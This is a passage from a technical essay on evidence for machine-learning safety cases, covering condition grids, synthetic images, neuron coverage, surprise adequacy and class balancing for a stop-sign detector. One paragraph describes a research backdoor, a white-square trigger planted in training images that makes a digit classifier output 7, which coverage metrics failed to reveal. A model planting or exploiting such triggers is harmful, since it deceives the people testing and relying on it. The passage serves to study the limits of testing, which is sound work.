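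Records of operation can partly check the list. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives the operating conditions from such records and flags regions with little data, but it cannot flag a variable that nobody recorded. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues. The first is the share of the operating domain that the recorded driving covers, and the second is the share of the recorded driving that fits a category in the catalogue. If the second is low, the catalogue is missing categories. This measure works for a catalogue of manoeuvres, because an unusual manoeuvre may fit no category. It helps little with the stop-sign grid, because nearly every picture has some level of rain, fog and damage and so fits a cell, whatever else it contains.

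### Where one value ends and the next begins

The stop-sign table lists obscuration as none, 10% or 50%, so a sign with 30% or 80% of its face covered has no obvious cell. It lists rain as none, low, medium or high, with no figures attached. If "high" begins at 8 millimetres an hour, the team could fill that cell with images taken at 10 millimetres an hour and never test a cloudburst at 60.

Finer divisions help, but splitting every value in two would multiply the number of cells by 64, to 110,592. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that safety guidelines such as ISO/PAS 8800 call for well-defined coverage but leave the boundaries to field-specific standards or, where there are none, to expert judgement. A coverage percentage therefore depends partly on the team's choices; for example, merging sparse cells with their neighbours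 raises it without adding images.

Even on a carefully numbered scale, one level can cover different conditions. In Wan and Wang's tests, the same level of "brightness" lightened some images and darkened others, which could have opposite effects for a stop sign.

Some researchers try to avoid boundaries by measuring the space that the samples occupy. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempts. Using the smallest convex shape around all the samples counts a large hole in the middle as covered. Drawing a sphere around each sample gives a result that depends heavily on the radius and can exceed 100%. Estimates of sample density work better with many variables, but someone still has to decide what density is too low.

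Every choice of boundary is harder to defend for a neural network because small changes to an input can alter the output. Hoss and colleagues cite this brittleness as an obstacle to using sampled tests to argue that the operating domain is covered.

### How many images speak for a cell

Suppose the detector misses 20% of signs in one cell. It will still detect the sign in a single test image from that cell four times out of five, and it will detect the signs in all of ten images about 11% of the time. Bringing the chance of seeing no misses below 5% takes 14 images per cell, or 24,192 images across 1,728 cells for one kind of sign.

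Those images must also differ from one another. "Severe damage" could mean a bent plate, faded paint or graffiti across the letters, and 14 frames of one bent sign provide no evidence about the other two kinds of damage. Similarly, the cell for 50% obscuration includes signs with the left half covered and signs with the top half covered.

Wan and Wang's results show how much testing a single example can miss. They used one version of each distortion at each strength, and the stronger version did not simply add damage to the weaker one. In one case, a model answered correctly with slight blur alone and with a few misread characters in the question alone, but changed its answer from "black" to "brown" when both were present. The same question passed all 25 tests that combined the strongest distortions. Across the Qwen models, 11–14% of questions that passed those 25 tests failed under another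 combination. A team therefore cannot assume that a model that passes under the harshest combinations will also pass under milder ones.

Cheng and colleagues' measure gives each value a weight, so some conditions can require more images than others. Their usual rule is to multiply the weights, so if heavy fog has weight 3 and darkness weight 2, the pair needs at least six images. This improves on counting any nonempty cell as covered. However, the weights are expert judgements about importance and do not follow from a target failure rate.

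### Filling empty cells with synthetic images

Simulation is attractive for cells that are dangerous or nearly impossible to fill on the road. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, recommend carefully mixing synthetic and real data to expose models to rare and hazardous scenes. Cheng and colleagues assume a generator that can produce a new image for any cell. Full coverage then takes only computing time, so it is weak evidence about the road.

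Synthetic inputs differ from real ones partly in how they reproduce individual effects. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A filter that adds the same grey haze to the whole picture would make a sign at 10 metres as faint as one at 80, and a model trained on such pictures could learn the wrong relation between size and contrast.

Combining effects is also difficult because software usually applies them one after another, and the order can change the image. With three distortions and six severity levels, Arif and colleagues count 216 tests if order is ignored and 916 if it matters. Real rain and fog reach the camera together, so a team that applies a fog filter over a rain filter has to justify the combination as well as each filter.

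Synthetic images also tend to vary only in the ways that somebody programmed. A thousand pictures of a half-covered sign may all use the same few drawings of ivy. They would make a sparse cell look well filled while adding very little variety. Conditions missing from the list would usually be missing from the simulation too.

A team can test the simulator in cells where it also has real images. If the detector finds 96% of signs in 500 real images of moderate rain and 97% in 500 synthetic ones, that supports using the simulator for moderate rain. Using it for heavy rain is still an extrapolation, but a much better one than if the rates had been 96% and 80%. The detector could make different errors on real and synthetic images even when the rates match, so the team should check which kinds of sign it misses in each set. The grid should show real and synthetic images as separate counts, because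 a cell with 3 real images and 500 synthetic ones needs a different argument from a cell with 503 real ones.

### Gaps that a grid makes visible

Defenders of grids can accept most of these criticisms. They reply that a team without a grid has the same blind spots and also cannot see the gaps a grid would reveal.

The size of a dataset does not show how much of the operating domain it covers. Stefani and colleagues examined 1.97 million rows of simulation data for VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided relative altitude into 100 ranges, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, which makes 192,000 cells. The data filled 6,455 of them, or 3.4%. Their program lists every empty cell, and engineers can turn each entry into a new simulation. The low figure is no criticism of the earlier simulations,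 which were not meant to fill a grid.

The grid also shows the team's simplifications. It would have had 55,296,000 cells if it had included the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice to the pilot. Stefani and colleagues held that speed constant and left out the previous advice. They then removed cells in which the aircraft could not come dangerously close in time or were already moving apart. This left 76,416 cells, and the data filled 2,001 of them.

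Stefani and colleagues describe these last cuts as conservative, which is reasonable for checking that the system responds to threats but less so for checking that it leaves safe aircraft alone. If an aircraft is below another and descending, a mistaken instruction to climb could create a conflict, but the reduced grid has no cell that covers this case. Readers can raise this objection only because Stefani and colleagues recorded what they removed and why. They also state that coverage is necessary but not sufficient for safety, since a test can reach a cell without showing that the model behaves correctly there.

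Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for data that are both representative and complete. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) checks the frequencies of conditions first and their combinations afterwards, on the grounds that adding data to correct the frequencies would invalidate an earlier check of combinations. But a combination that is already covered stays covered when data are added, whereas adding examples of rare combinations distorts the frequencies. This is another reason to keep two test sets.

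The reply justifies using a grid to find missing data, but not treating a full grid as proof that the data are sufficient. A safety case can avoid that inference by making a narrower claim. The stop-sign team might write: "For each of the 183 pairs of values, the verification data contain at least 30 real images of at least 10 different signs, except for the six pairs listed below." The team would attach the list of conditions, the measured boundaries between values and its reasons for accepting the six exceptions. An assessor could then ask why the list of conditions omits distance.

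## Neuron coverage and other measures taken inside the network

A grid of conditions can only reveal gaps in coverage of the conditions somebody listed, whereas measures taken inside the network need no list. The tester runs the test images, records which parts of the network activate, and looks for parts that did not. If this worked as code coverage does in ordinary software, it might expose conditions that nobody had thought of.

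Pei and colleagues proposed the first such measure in the 2017 study that found code coverage uninformative for networks. They compare a network with a program that has a bug in a branch that runs only when the input equals one particular number. Random tests will almost certainly miss the bug, but a coverage report will show that the branch never ran. Their example network classifies images as cars or faces, and has one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red things. If it mistakes a clown for a car, ordinary testing will probably miss the error because few photographs show a red nose.

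### Counting active neurons

A neuron in a network adds up the outputs of the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. If $\text{out}(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$, the neuron coverage of a test set $T$ at threshold $t$ is

$$NC(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|},$$

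where $N$ is the set of all neurons.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs and six hidden neurons in two layers:

$$a_1 = 4x_1 + x_2, \quad a_2 = -2x_2, \quad a_3 = -x_1 + x_2,$$

$$b_1 = 2a_1 - 7a_2 + a_3, \quad b_2 = 3a_1 + 6a_2 - 5a_3, \quad b_3 = -a_1 + 4a_2 + 9a_3.$$

ReLU turns each negative sum into zero before the next layer uses it. Three inputs give these outputs:

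| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |

With a threshold of 0, the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) activate every neuron except $a_3$, so their neuron coverage is 5/6, or 83%. Raising the threshold to 1 lowers their coverage to 50%. The inputs (0, −1) and (0, 1) reach 100% at threshold 0, although two points provide very little evidence of how the network behaves elsewhere.

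Neuron coverage also doesn't measure whether tests activate neurons in combination, as a picture of a clown's red nose would. A photograph of a red car activates a neuron that responds to red, and an ordinary portrait activates one that responds to noses. Both neurons then count as covered, so the tester has no reason to look for a picture that activates them together.

### Finer measures

DeepGauge, a 2018 framework, added several measures that record more than whether a neuron was active. Two of them, k-multisection and boundary coverage, use each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, while top-k coverage ranks the neurons within a layer.

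- **k-multisection coverage** divides each neuron's training range into $k$ equal sections and reports the share of all sections that the test set reaches. If $b_2$ ranged from 0 to 12 in training and $k$ is 4, the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) reach two of its four sections, with outputs of 1.2 and 12.
- **Boundary coverage** counts how often a test pushes a neuron above its training maximum or below its training minimum, with two targets per neuron. A variant, strong neuron activation coverage, counts only the upper target.
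- **Top-k coverage** is the share of neurons that are among the $k$ most active in their layer for at least one test. With $k = 1$, the same two inputs cover $a_1$, $a_2$ and $b_2$, or 50%.

Half of the targets in boundary coverage may be unreachable for ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron that was ever inactive in training has a minimum output of zero, and no input can push it lower.

Sun and colleagues adapted a stricter kind of code coverage, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation guidance applies to the most critical software. It requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a valve opens if the pressure exceeds 8 bar and the maintenance switch is off. Three tests are enough: 9 bar with the switch off, 5 bar with it off, and 9 bar with it on.

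In the network version, a neuron in one layer serves as the condition and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. A pair of neurons has "sign-sign" coverage if both neurons' weighted sums change sign between two test inputs while every other neuron in the condition's layer keeps its sign. Three variants replace one or both sign changes with a large change in value. Sun and colleagues prove that full sign-sign coverage requires full neuron coverage, so sign-sign coverage is the more demanding measure.

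Their own example shows a weakness, because a pair of neurons counts as covered even though another neuron causes the sign change. Between (0.1, 0) and (0, −1), the sum for $a_1$ goes from 0.4 to −1 and the sum for $b_1$ from 0.8 to −14. The other two first-layer neurons keep their signs (zero counts as positive), so the pair $a_1$ and $b_1$ counts as covered. But the fall in $a_1$'s output lowers $b_1$ by only 0.8. The rest of the drop comes from $a_2$, which rose from 0 to 2 without changing sign. If $a_2$ had stayed at zero, $b_1$ would have fallen only to zero and kept its sign. A neuron can therefore change the result while keeping its sign, unlike a true-or-false condition in a program, which has no influence when it is held fixed.

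Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, came closer to addressing the clown problem. They take two neurons in one layer and one in the next, and check whether the tests have produced every on-off combination for each pair among the three. LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, has 651,720 such triples. After 550 tests generated by a program to raise coverage, average coverage across three digit-recognition networks was 31% on this measure and 98.5% on neuron coverage.

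Requiring every on-off pattern of the whole network would be stricter still, but even the toy network could have up to 64 patterns. LeNet-5, in which Pei and colleagues count 268 neurons, could have up to about $5 \times 10^{80}$.

### Surprise relative to the training data

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) object in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* that counting neurons reveals little about any single input. They record the outputs of all the neurons as one vector, called the activation trace, and measure how far a new input's trace is from those of the training data.

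One version estimates how densely the training traces fill the region around the new trace and takes the negative logarithm of that density. The other, for classifiers, uses distances. Let $x_a$ be the nearest training input that the network puts in the same class as the new input $x$, and let $x_b$ be the nearest training input to $x_a$ from any other class. Then

$$DSA(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to } x_a}{\text{distance from } x_a \text{ to } x_b}.$$

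A value of 0.2 means that $x$ lies close to training examples of its class. A value of 1.5 means that $x$ is further from the nearest training example of its class than that example is from another class. To compute coverage, Kim and colleagues divide the range from zero to a chosen upper limit into equal buckets and report the share of buckets that contain at least one test input. They need the limit because the value can be arbitrarily high, and an input can score high while being useless as a test, such as a photograph of a traffic sign given to an animal classifier.

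In two standard test sets, the networks classified the most surprising images least accurately. Kim and colleagues also added adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for people to notice that make a network err. Adding five kinds of them to 10,000 test images of digits raised distance-based surprise coverage from 46% to 72%, but raised neuron coverage only from 43% to 45%.

However, the scores can be misleading. In the last hidden layer of the digit network, one kind of adversarial example had lower density-based surprise scores than ordinary test images.

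### Coverage as a way to find failures

Someone might make three separate claims for these measures: that searching for inputs that raise coverage finds failures, that a test set with higher coverage is better, and that high coverage supports a safety claim. Evidence for one claim does not automatically support the others.

The original evidence about finding failures comes from DeepXplore, a tool that Pei and colleagues built. It starts with an image that three networks classify alike and changes the pixels in small steps. It chooses each step to make one network disagree with the other two and to activate a neuron that has been inactive so far. The tool needs no correct label, because when the networks disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks, on average one per second on a laptop. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on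 a road image but turned right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

Pei and colleagues tested how much the coverage goal contributed by running the search on digit images with and without it, using 2,000 starting images each time.

| Run | Disagreements without the coverage goal | Disagreements with it | Neuron coverage without it | Neuron coverage with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 69.4% | 70.6% |
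| 2 | 789 | 680 | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 68.9% | 70.2% |

The coverage goal lowered the number of disagreements by 10–14%. Pei and colleagues argue that it steered the search toward more diverse errors instead of variants of the same one, and their diversity score rose in all three runs. But the score is the average pixel difference between a generated image and its starting image, and in this experiment the tool could only make images lighter or darker. A higher score therefore mostly means a bigger change in brightness and does not show that the tool found more distinct faults.

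Sun and colleagues generated tests for ten digit-classification networks and reached sign-sign coverage of 87–100%. Between 6% and 19% of the resulting input pairs were adversarial. The search again favoured adversarial pairs, because it looked for inputs that were as close together as possible, and a pair is adversarial when its inputs are close but have different labels.

Later comparisons have mostly been unfavourable to neuron coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) used four image datasets to repeat and extend an earlier study by Yan and colleagues. It compared DeepHunter, which transforms images and keeps those that raise coverage, with two attacks that follow the gradient directly towards an error. The networks misclassified significantly more of the images from the gradient attacks. The paper also describes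 a 2020 experiment in which Harel-Canada and colleagues added a reward for neuron coverage to one of these attacks and found that the attack became worse at producing adversarial examples. This result agrees with the three DeepXplore runs.

Still, DeepHunter did find failures that the gradient attacks missed. After Yang and colleagues retrained networks to resist the gradient attacks, accuracy on DeepHunter's images fell. A team that tested only with gradient attacks could miss these failures, and some would matter on the road, because DeepHunter's changes include rotation and blur. But this does not show that neuron coverage helped find them, because a team could rotate and blur its stop-sign images without measuring coverage.

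### Coverage as a measure of a test set

Pei and colleagues offered several results to show that neuron coverage measures how thorough a test set is. Ten random inputs covered at most 34% of the neurons in any network at a threshold of 0.75. The full MNIST test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 57.7% of the neurons in LeNet-1, 76.4% in LeNet-4 and 83.6% in LeNet-5. In LeNet-5, two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons, compared with 46 for images of different digits, so the set of active neurons partly reflects which digit an image shows.

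Neuron coverage can be very easy to achieve at lower thresholds, although these figures make it look hard. Sekhon and Fleming cite an experiment in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage. They found that two inputs were enough for LeNet-1 and that the search kept finding errors after coverage was complete. But in the same paper, ten random inputs averaged only 30.5% over the three LeNet networks, also at a threshold of 0. How quickly coverage saturates depends on the network and the inputs.

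Measured coverage also depends on the settings. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran the standard test sets for several networks through one tool. The table below includes ResNet20, which classifies small colour photographs, and TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line of a runway.

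| Measure | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 96.1% | 100% | 67.7% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 31.0% | 74.0% | 99.2% | 61.8% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 23.8% | 67.1% | 14.0% | 52.9% |
| k-multisection, $k$ = 10 | 95.0% | 90.7% | 98.8% | 62.4% |
| k-multisection, $k$ = 1,000 | 60.2% | 59.1% | 71.2% | 43.5% |
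| Boundary coverage | 0.9% | 0.6% | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| MC/DC, sign-sign | 5.8% | 10.6% | 24.7% | 27.6% |
| MC/DC, value-value | 100% | 15.2% | 99.6% | 46.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 reduces ResNet20's coverage from almost complete to 14% on the same tests. Figures may not be comparable even at the same threshold. On the full MNIST test set, with a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues reported 57.7% coverage for LeNet-1, while Usman and colleagues later reported 23.8%. The two teams trained their networks separately, and Pei and colleagues rescaled the outputs within a layer where necessary. Pei and colleagues also list 52 neurons, whereas the percentages in the later study fit a count of 42. An assessor could not tell from either coverage figure alone whether the tests were good.

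A higher figure is also not obviously better. A representative sample drawn from the same source as the training data should rarely produce neuron activations outside the range seen in training, so its boundary coverage should be close to zero. Raising that coverage means adding inputs unlike the training data, which may be useful stress tests or images that no camera would produce.

Usman and colleagues also tested whether the measures detect a lack of variety. They built test sets of 800 images containing between one and ten of the digits. Eleven of the fourteen measures and settings gave their highest score to the set with all ten digits, while the network's accuracy stayed between 95% and 98% however many digits were included. Neuron coverage at threshold 0 could not separate the sets, because it was already 100% for a single digit. The experiment is still the best evidence in favour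 of coverage as a measure of test sets. Counting the labels would have revealed the missing digits with less work, but a team has no labels for features that it never thought to record. The experiment does not show whether coverage would detect a lack of variety in such features, for example the ways in which stop signs get damaged.

Other researchers tested whether coverage correlates with robustness to adversarial changes. The largest of these studies is *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Dong, Liu and colleagues trained 25 networks on two image datasets, then retrained each one three times with different adversarial examples, for 100 networks in all. They compared eight coverage measures with estimates of robustness using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank all the networks identically and −1 if the rankings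 are opposite. Neuron coverage had a correlation between −0.16 and −0.29 with one family of robustness scores and no significant correlation with another measure. Ignoring ties, −0.29 means that the network with higher coverage was more robust in only about 36% of pairs.

For each dataset, Dong and colleagues ran all the networks on the same test images. They therefore showed that coverage is a poor way to rank networks, but did not show whether the same is true for test sets. In their retraining experiment, which comes closer to the question about test sets, adversarial examples that raised coverage more did not produce larger gains in robustness. The correlations also varied between families of networks, and those for GoogLeNet often had the opposite sign to the others.

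Dong and colleagues suggest that the measures may be too weak to separate robust networks from fragile ones. They cite a 2019 study, apparently the one by Li and colleagues on misleading structural criteria, which found adversarial examples throughout the regions that coverage measures divide the input space into. If failures lie in every region, a test set can include one input from each region and still miss nearly all the failures. Testing a single image from a cell of the stop-sign grid can likewise miss failures elsewhere in that cell.

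Yang and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. They used DeepHunter's transformations to produce images that a network misclassified, then separated the images that raised coverage from those that did not. They retrained networks on each group and compared them on eleven measures, mostly of their responses to adversarial examples. None of the differences was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. Some of those p-values were fairly low, so the result does not prove that the groups were equally useful. But if coverage identified much better tests, this comparison should have shown an advantage.

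A safety case also needs more than robustness to adversarial changes. A sign detector could resist every small pixel change and still miss signs in fog, so these studies give little evidence about whether coverage predicts failures in ordinary operation.

### What an idle neuron means

The analogy with code coverage fails most clearly when the tests leave a gap. If a test suite never runs a branch of the boiler program, engineers can investigate NASA's four explanations and compare the branch with the written requirements. Usman and colleagues show a network with a neuron that no test had activated, and they suggest that either the network does not need the neuron or the tests are inadequate. An engineer has no basis for choosing between these explanations because no document states what the neuron is for.

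The choice matters because the easiest way to close the gap, deleting inactive neurons, may make the network worse. Almost a third of TinyTaxiNet's neurons stayed inactive on all 7,386 test images. Deleting neurons whose output was always zero would raise coverage to 100% without changing the network's answer on any test image. But if some of those neurons respond to a wet runway and the test set has no images of one, the network would lose that response.

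A covered neuron may also compute the wrong value. In the toy network, suppose that a fault in training changes the weight 6 in the formula for $b_2$ to 0.6. For the input (0, −1), the output of $b_2$ falls from 12 to 1.2, but neuron coverage at threshold 0 stays the same. Code coverage likewise does not detect a mistyped pressure limit in the boiler program, but a programmer can compare that limit with the requirement, whereas no requirement states what the weight should be.

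Usman and colleagues give a more realistic example, a network with a backdoor. They added a white square to the corner of 600 of the 60,000 training images so that the network would learn to read any digit with a square as a 7. The network was right on 98.6% of normal test images and 10.4% of those with the square. In an ordinary program, this rule would probably be a separate branch. A coverage report would show that the branch had never run, and a reviewer would find no requirement for it. In the network, the same neurons process the square and the digits. Neuron coverage at threshold 0 was already 100% on a test set with no squares, and replacing a tenth of the images with ones that had the square barely changed any version of neuron coverage or MC/DC.

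Scores for five of the finer settings, including boundary coverage, did rise, but only after the researchers added the squares to the test set. A tester who did not know about the backdoor would have seen only the original scores and had no standard value to compare them with.

The same difficulty affects the use of neuron coverage to find conditions that nobody listed, which was the original hope. If all of a team's training images come from summer, nothing in training would have produced a neuron for snow, so no such neuron would stay idle during testing to reveal the gap. Summer test images alone could then reach full coverage. A snowy image would probably get a high surprise score, but somebody would first have to supply one.

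### Replies and newer work

If critics reject neuron coverage only because its correlations are weak, defenders can fairly reply that code coverage is an imperfect guide too. Yang and colleagues mention evidence that code coverage may not strongly indicate how effective a test suite is, yet aviation engineers still rely on it. However, engineers value code coverage largely because they can trace each gap to its cause, and a neuron coverage report does not let them do this.

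Another reply is that the criticism applies to crude versions of the idea. The digit experiment shows that finer measures distinguish between test sets with the same neuron coverage. But the finer measures are harder to interpret. Nobody has a safety reason for dividing a neuron's range into 1,000 sections instead of 10, although doing so lowers LeNet-1's coverage from 95% to 60%.

Work from 2025 is divided on the original analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still reasons that running more of a program's statements makes testers more likely to find a fault, and uses neuron activity to judge whether inputs have covered all possible cases. But a neuron may respond to many different kinds of image, so its activation doesn't show that a particular case has been tested. *NCCR* (2025) calls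 the attempt to raise neuron coverage blindly "unreasonable". It recorded the neuron outputs of three LeNet networks for 1,000 digit images and found that images of the same digit produced very similar patterns, while different digits activated different neurons. A correct image of a 3 therefore shouldn't be expected to activate the neurons that respond to an 8. The paper uses the rate at which coverage changes instead.

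Language models would make saturation worse. They process text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each neuron produces an output for every token. A tester who counts a neuron as covered if it is active for any token will find that long texts cover almost everything. If a neuron is active for 1% of tokens, independently each time, a text of 500 tokens activates it at least once with probability

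$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%.$$

Counting each text as a whole, or looking at combinations of neurons, would make the measure harder to satisfy, but a tester would still need evidence that the new measure is related to wrong or harmful answers. The experiments on image networks cannot provide that evidence, especially as the correlations Dong and colleagues found differed even between families of image classifiers.

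### Neuron coverage in a safety case

In early work, Sun and colleagues expected their measures to contribute to safety cases as evidence of adversarial robustness. They also cite guidance from 2019 that asks developers to verify a learning algorithm with an appropriate level of coverage but does not specify what the tests should cover. Four years later, Usman and colleagues still described structural coverage as something that could be used in certification, because it resembles measures engineers already know. Neither paper names a standard that accepts neuron coverage or related measures as evidence that a network is safe.

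A developer could cite such a figure under UL 4600, which sets no pass marks. An assessor could then ask why 90% is enough and what kind of failure might go undetected in the remaining 10%, and the studies above provide no answer to either question. A low figure is somewhat more useful because it gives a reason to re-examine the test set. Usman and colleagues interpreted TinyTaxiNet's scores this way, and noted that its test images came from a simulator. In Bloomfield and colleagues' terms, a low score could be an undercutting defeater for the claim that testing was thorough, but removing the defeater would not establish the claim.

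Surprise scores are more useful for deciding which data to label. A team with 100,000 unlabelled frames from its cars could have people label the 1,000 most surprising ones and check the detector's answers. The team should also label a random sample, because the detector can fail on frames with low surprise scores too. The evidence in the safety case would be the detector's results on the labelled frames, and the team would cite the surprise scores only to explain how it chose some of them.

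## Balance: rare classes, rare dangers and true frequencies

If a team labels its 1,000 most surprising frames, odd scenes become far more common in its data than they are on the road. Balancing the classes does the same for rare classes. AMLAS requires enough samples of each class to meet the safety requirements, and DR4 in the stop-sign example requires equal numbers. In *Sufficiency of training data*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson describe balance as an internal view of the dataset as an abstract entity, and completeness as an external view of the dataset within its operating domain.

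A dataset with equal class sizes is a representative sample only if the classes are equally common in operation. If one frame in a thousand contains a stop sign, a representative set of 100,000 frames has about 100 with a sign and a balanced set has 50,000. Both sets are useful, but a score measured on one can be a very poor estimate of the score on the other.

### One detector, two precisions

Suppose the stop-sign detector only just meets its requirements. It finds the sign in 95% of the frames that contain one, and reports a sign in 1% of the frames that don't. Its precision is the share of its reports that are correct.

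| | Half the frames contain a sign | One frame in 1,000 contains a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a sign | 50,000 | 100 |
| Signs found | 47,500 | 95 |
| Frames without a sign | 50,000 | 99,900 |
| False detections | 500 | 999 |
| Precision | 99.0% | 8.7% |

The detector is the same in both columns. If it has detection rate $s$ and false detection rate $f$, and a share $\pi$ of the frames contain a sign, then

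$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The team has to calculate the precision for the road from $s$ and $f$ instead of reusing the 99%. It can measure both on the balanced set, as long as the frames within each class are typical of that class.

MLR1 requires a mean average precision of 0.90 but doesn't specify what share of the test frames must contain a sign. Precision depends on that share, so a team could raise its score by removing empty frames.

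Plain accuracy has the opposite problem, because it looks best on data with natural frequencies. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, recall a mammography dataset on which a decision tree was about 97% accurate, while always predicting the majority class was 97.68% accurate.

### Balancing the training data

Suppose the training data consist of 100 frames with a sign and 99,900 without. Developers have several ways to keep the model from neglecting the signs:

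- Undersampling keeps the 100 frames with a sign and only 100 of the others.
- Oversampling repeats each frame with a sign 999 times.
- Loss weighting leaves the data alone and multiplies the loss on each frame with a sign by 999.
- Threshold shifting leaves the training alone and lowers the score at which the model reports a sign.

Oversampling and loss weighting give the same total loss. Neither adds any new signs.

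SMOTE, a technique from 2002, creates new examples instead of copies. It picks a rare example $x_i$ and one of its nearest neighbours $x_j$ in the same class, and places a new point between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Interpolating between examples makes some sense for tables of numbers, where a point halfway between two patients may describe a plausible third. It makes less sense for photographs, because averaging two of them produces a double exposure.

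Any remedy that changes the mix or weighting of the training data also distorts the model's probabilities. The prior odds of a sign are 1 to 1 in balanced data but 1 to 999 on the road. By Bayes' rule, a model that has learned the balanced data perfectly will output odds 999 times too high on the road. A score of 0.9 then corresponds to a true probability of about 0.9%, which matters if the car's planner treats scores as probabilities.

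These methods help less than their popularity suggests. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models with and without resampling to equal class sizes, using ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Oversampling lowered the AUC by 0.002, undersampling by 0.004 and SMOTE by 0.01, and the predicted probabilities became less accurate. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that resampling made logistic regression strongly overestimate the risk of the rare outcome. Shifting the decision threshold balanced false positives and false negatives about as well as resampling did.

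Researchers disagree about how easily a team can correct the probabilities. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations in which standard recalibration did not fully correct them. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), which tested tree-based models on five datasets, found that one recalibration step cut the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies by up to 66%. It also found that dividing out the change in odds corrects the probabilities after undersampling but not after SMOTE, because SMOTE changes what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is.

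Most of this evidence comes from tabular data, but detectors show a similar trade-off. In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) explain that class-balanced resampling causes more false detections of rare classes. When they switched it off for the last 5 of 20 passes through the data, one laser-based detector's average precision rose from 4.3 to 7.4 out of 100 on the rarest classes but fell from 77.1 to 73.8 on the common ones. Another detector's average precision fell on both.

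Almost any training mix is acceptable in a safety case if the test data are sound, so splitting the data before resampling matters more than which remedy for class imbalance is used. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of SMOTE applications resample the whole dataset before splitting it, which can put copies or blends of test examples into the training data.

### Weighting test results back to the road

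A team that has tested on an unrepresentative set can still estimate performance in operation by importance weighting. It gives each test input $x_i$ the weight

$$w(x_i) = \frac{p_{\text{operation}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{test}}(x_i)},$$

and estimates the error rate as

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for whole images, so in practice the team would weight by condition and assume that the images within each condition are typical.

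Take again the detector that misses 1% of signs in clear weather and 20% in heavy rain, with heavy rain in 5% of driving. The test set has 500 clear frames and 500 rainy ones, all with signs, and the detector misses 5 and 100 of them. The unweighted miss rate is 10.5%. Each clear frame gets a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and each rainy frame 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, so the weighted rate is

$$\frac{5 \times 1.9 + 100 \times 0.1}{1{,}000} = 1.95\%.$$

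Uneven weights usually make an estimate less certain. Survey statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting biased samples, describes as roughly the number of independent observations that would give the same variance without weights.

| Test set | Weight, clear | Weight, rain | Effective sample size | Standard error |
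|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 clear, 500 rain | 1.9 | 0.1 | 552 | 0.4 points |
| 50 clear, 950 rain | 19 | 0.05 | 55 | 1.3 points |

A team might get the second set if it were too eager to follow the AMLAS advice to seek out hard cases. If the detector misses 190 of the set's signs in rain and none in clear weather, the estimate is 1.0%. One miss in clear weather raises it to 2.9%.

The first set is more precise than its effective sample size suggests, because the formula for effective sample size ignores where the errors are. Its standard error is about the same as for 1,000 frames drawn in road proportions, since the extra frames went to the condition with most of the uncertainty. Moderate over-representation of hard conditions can therefore leave the overall estimate just as precise, and a single test set may then serve for both finding weaknesses and estimating the overall rate.

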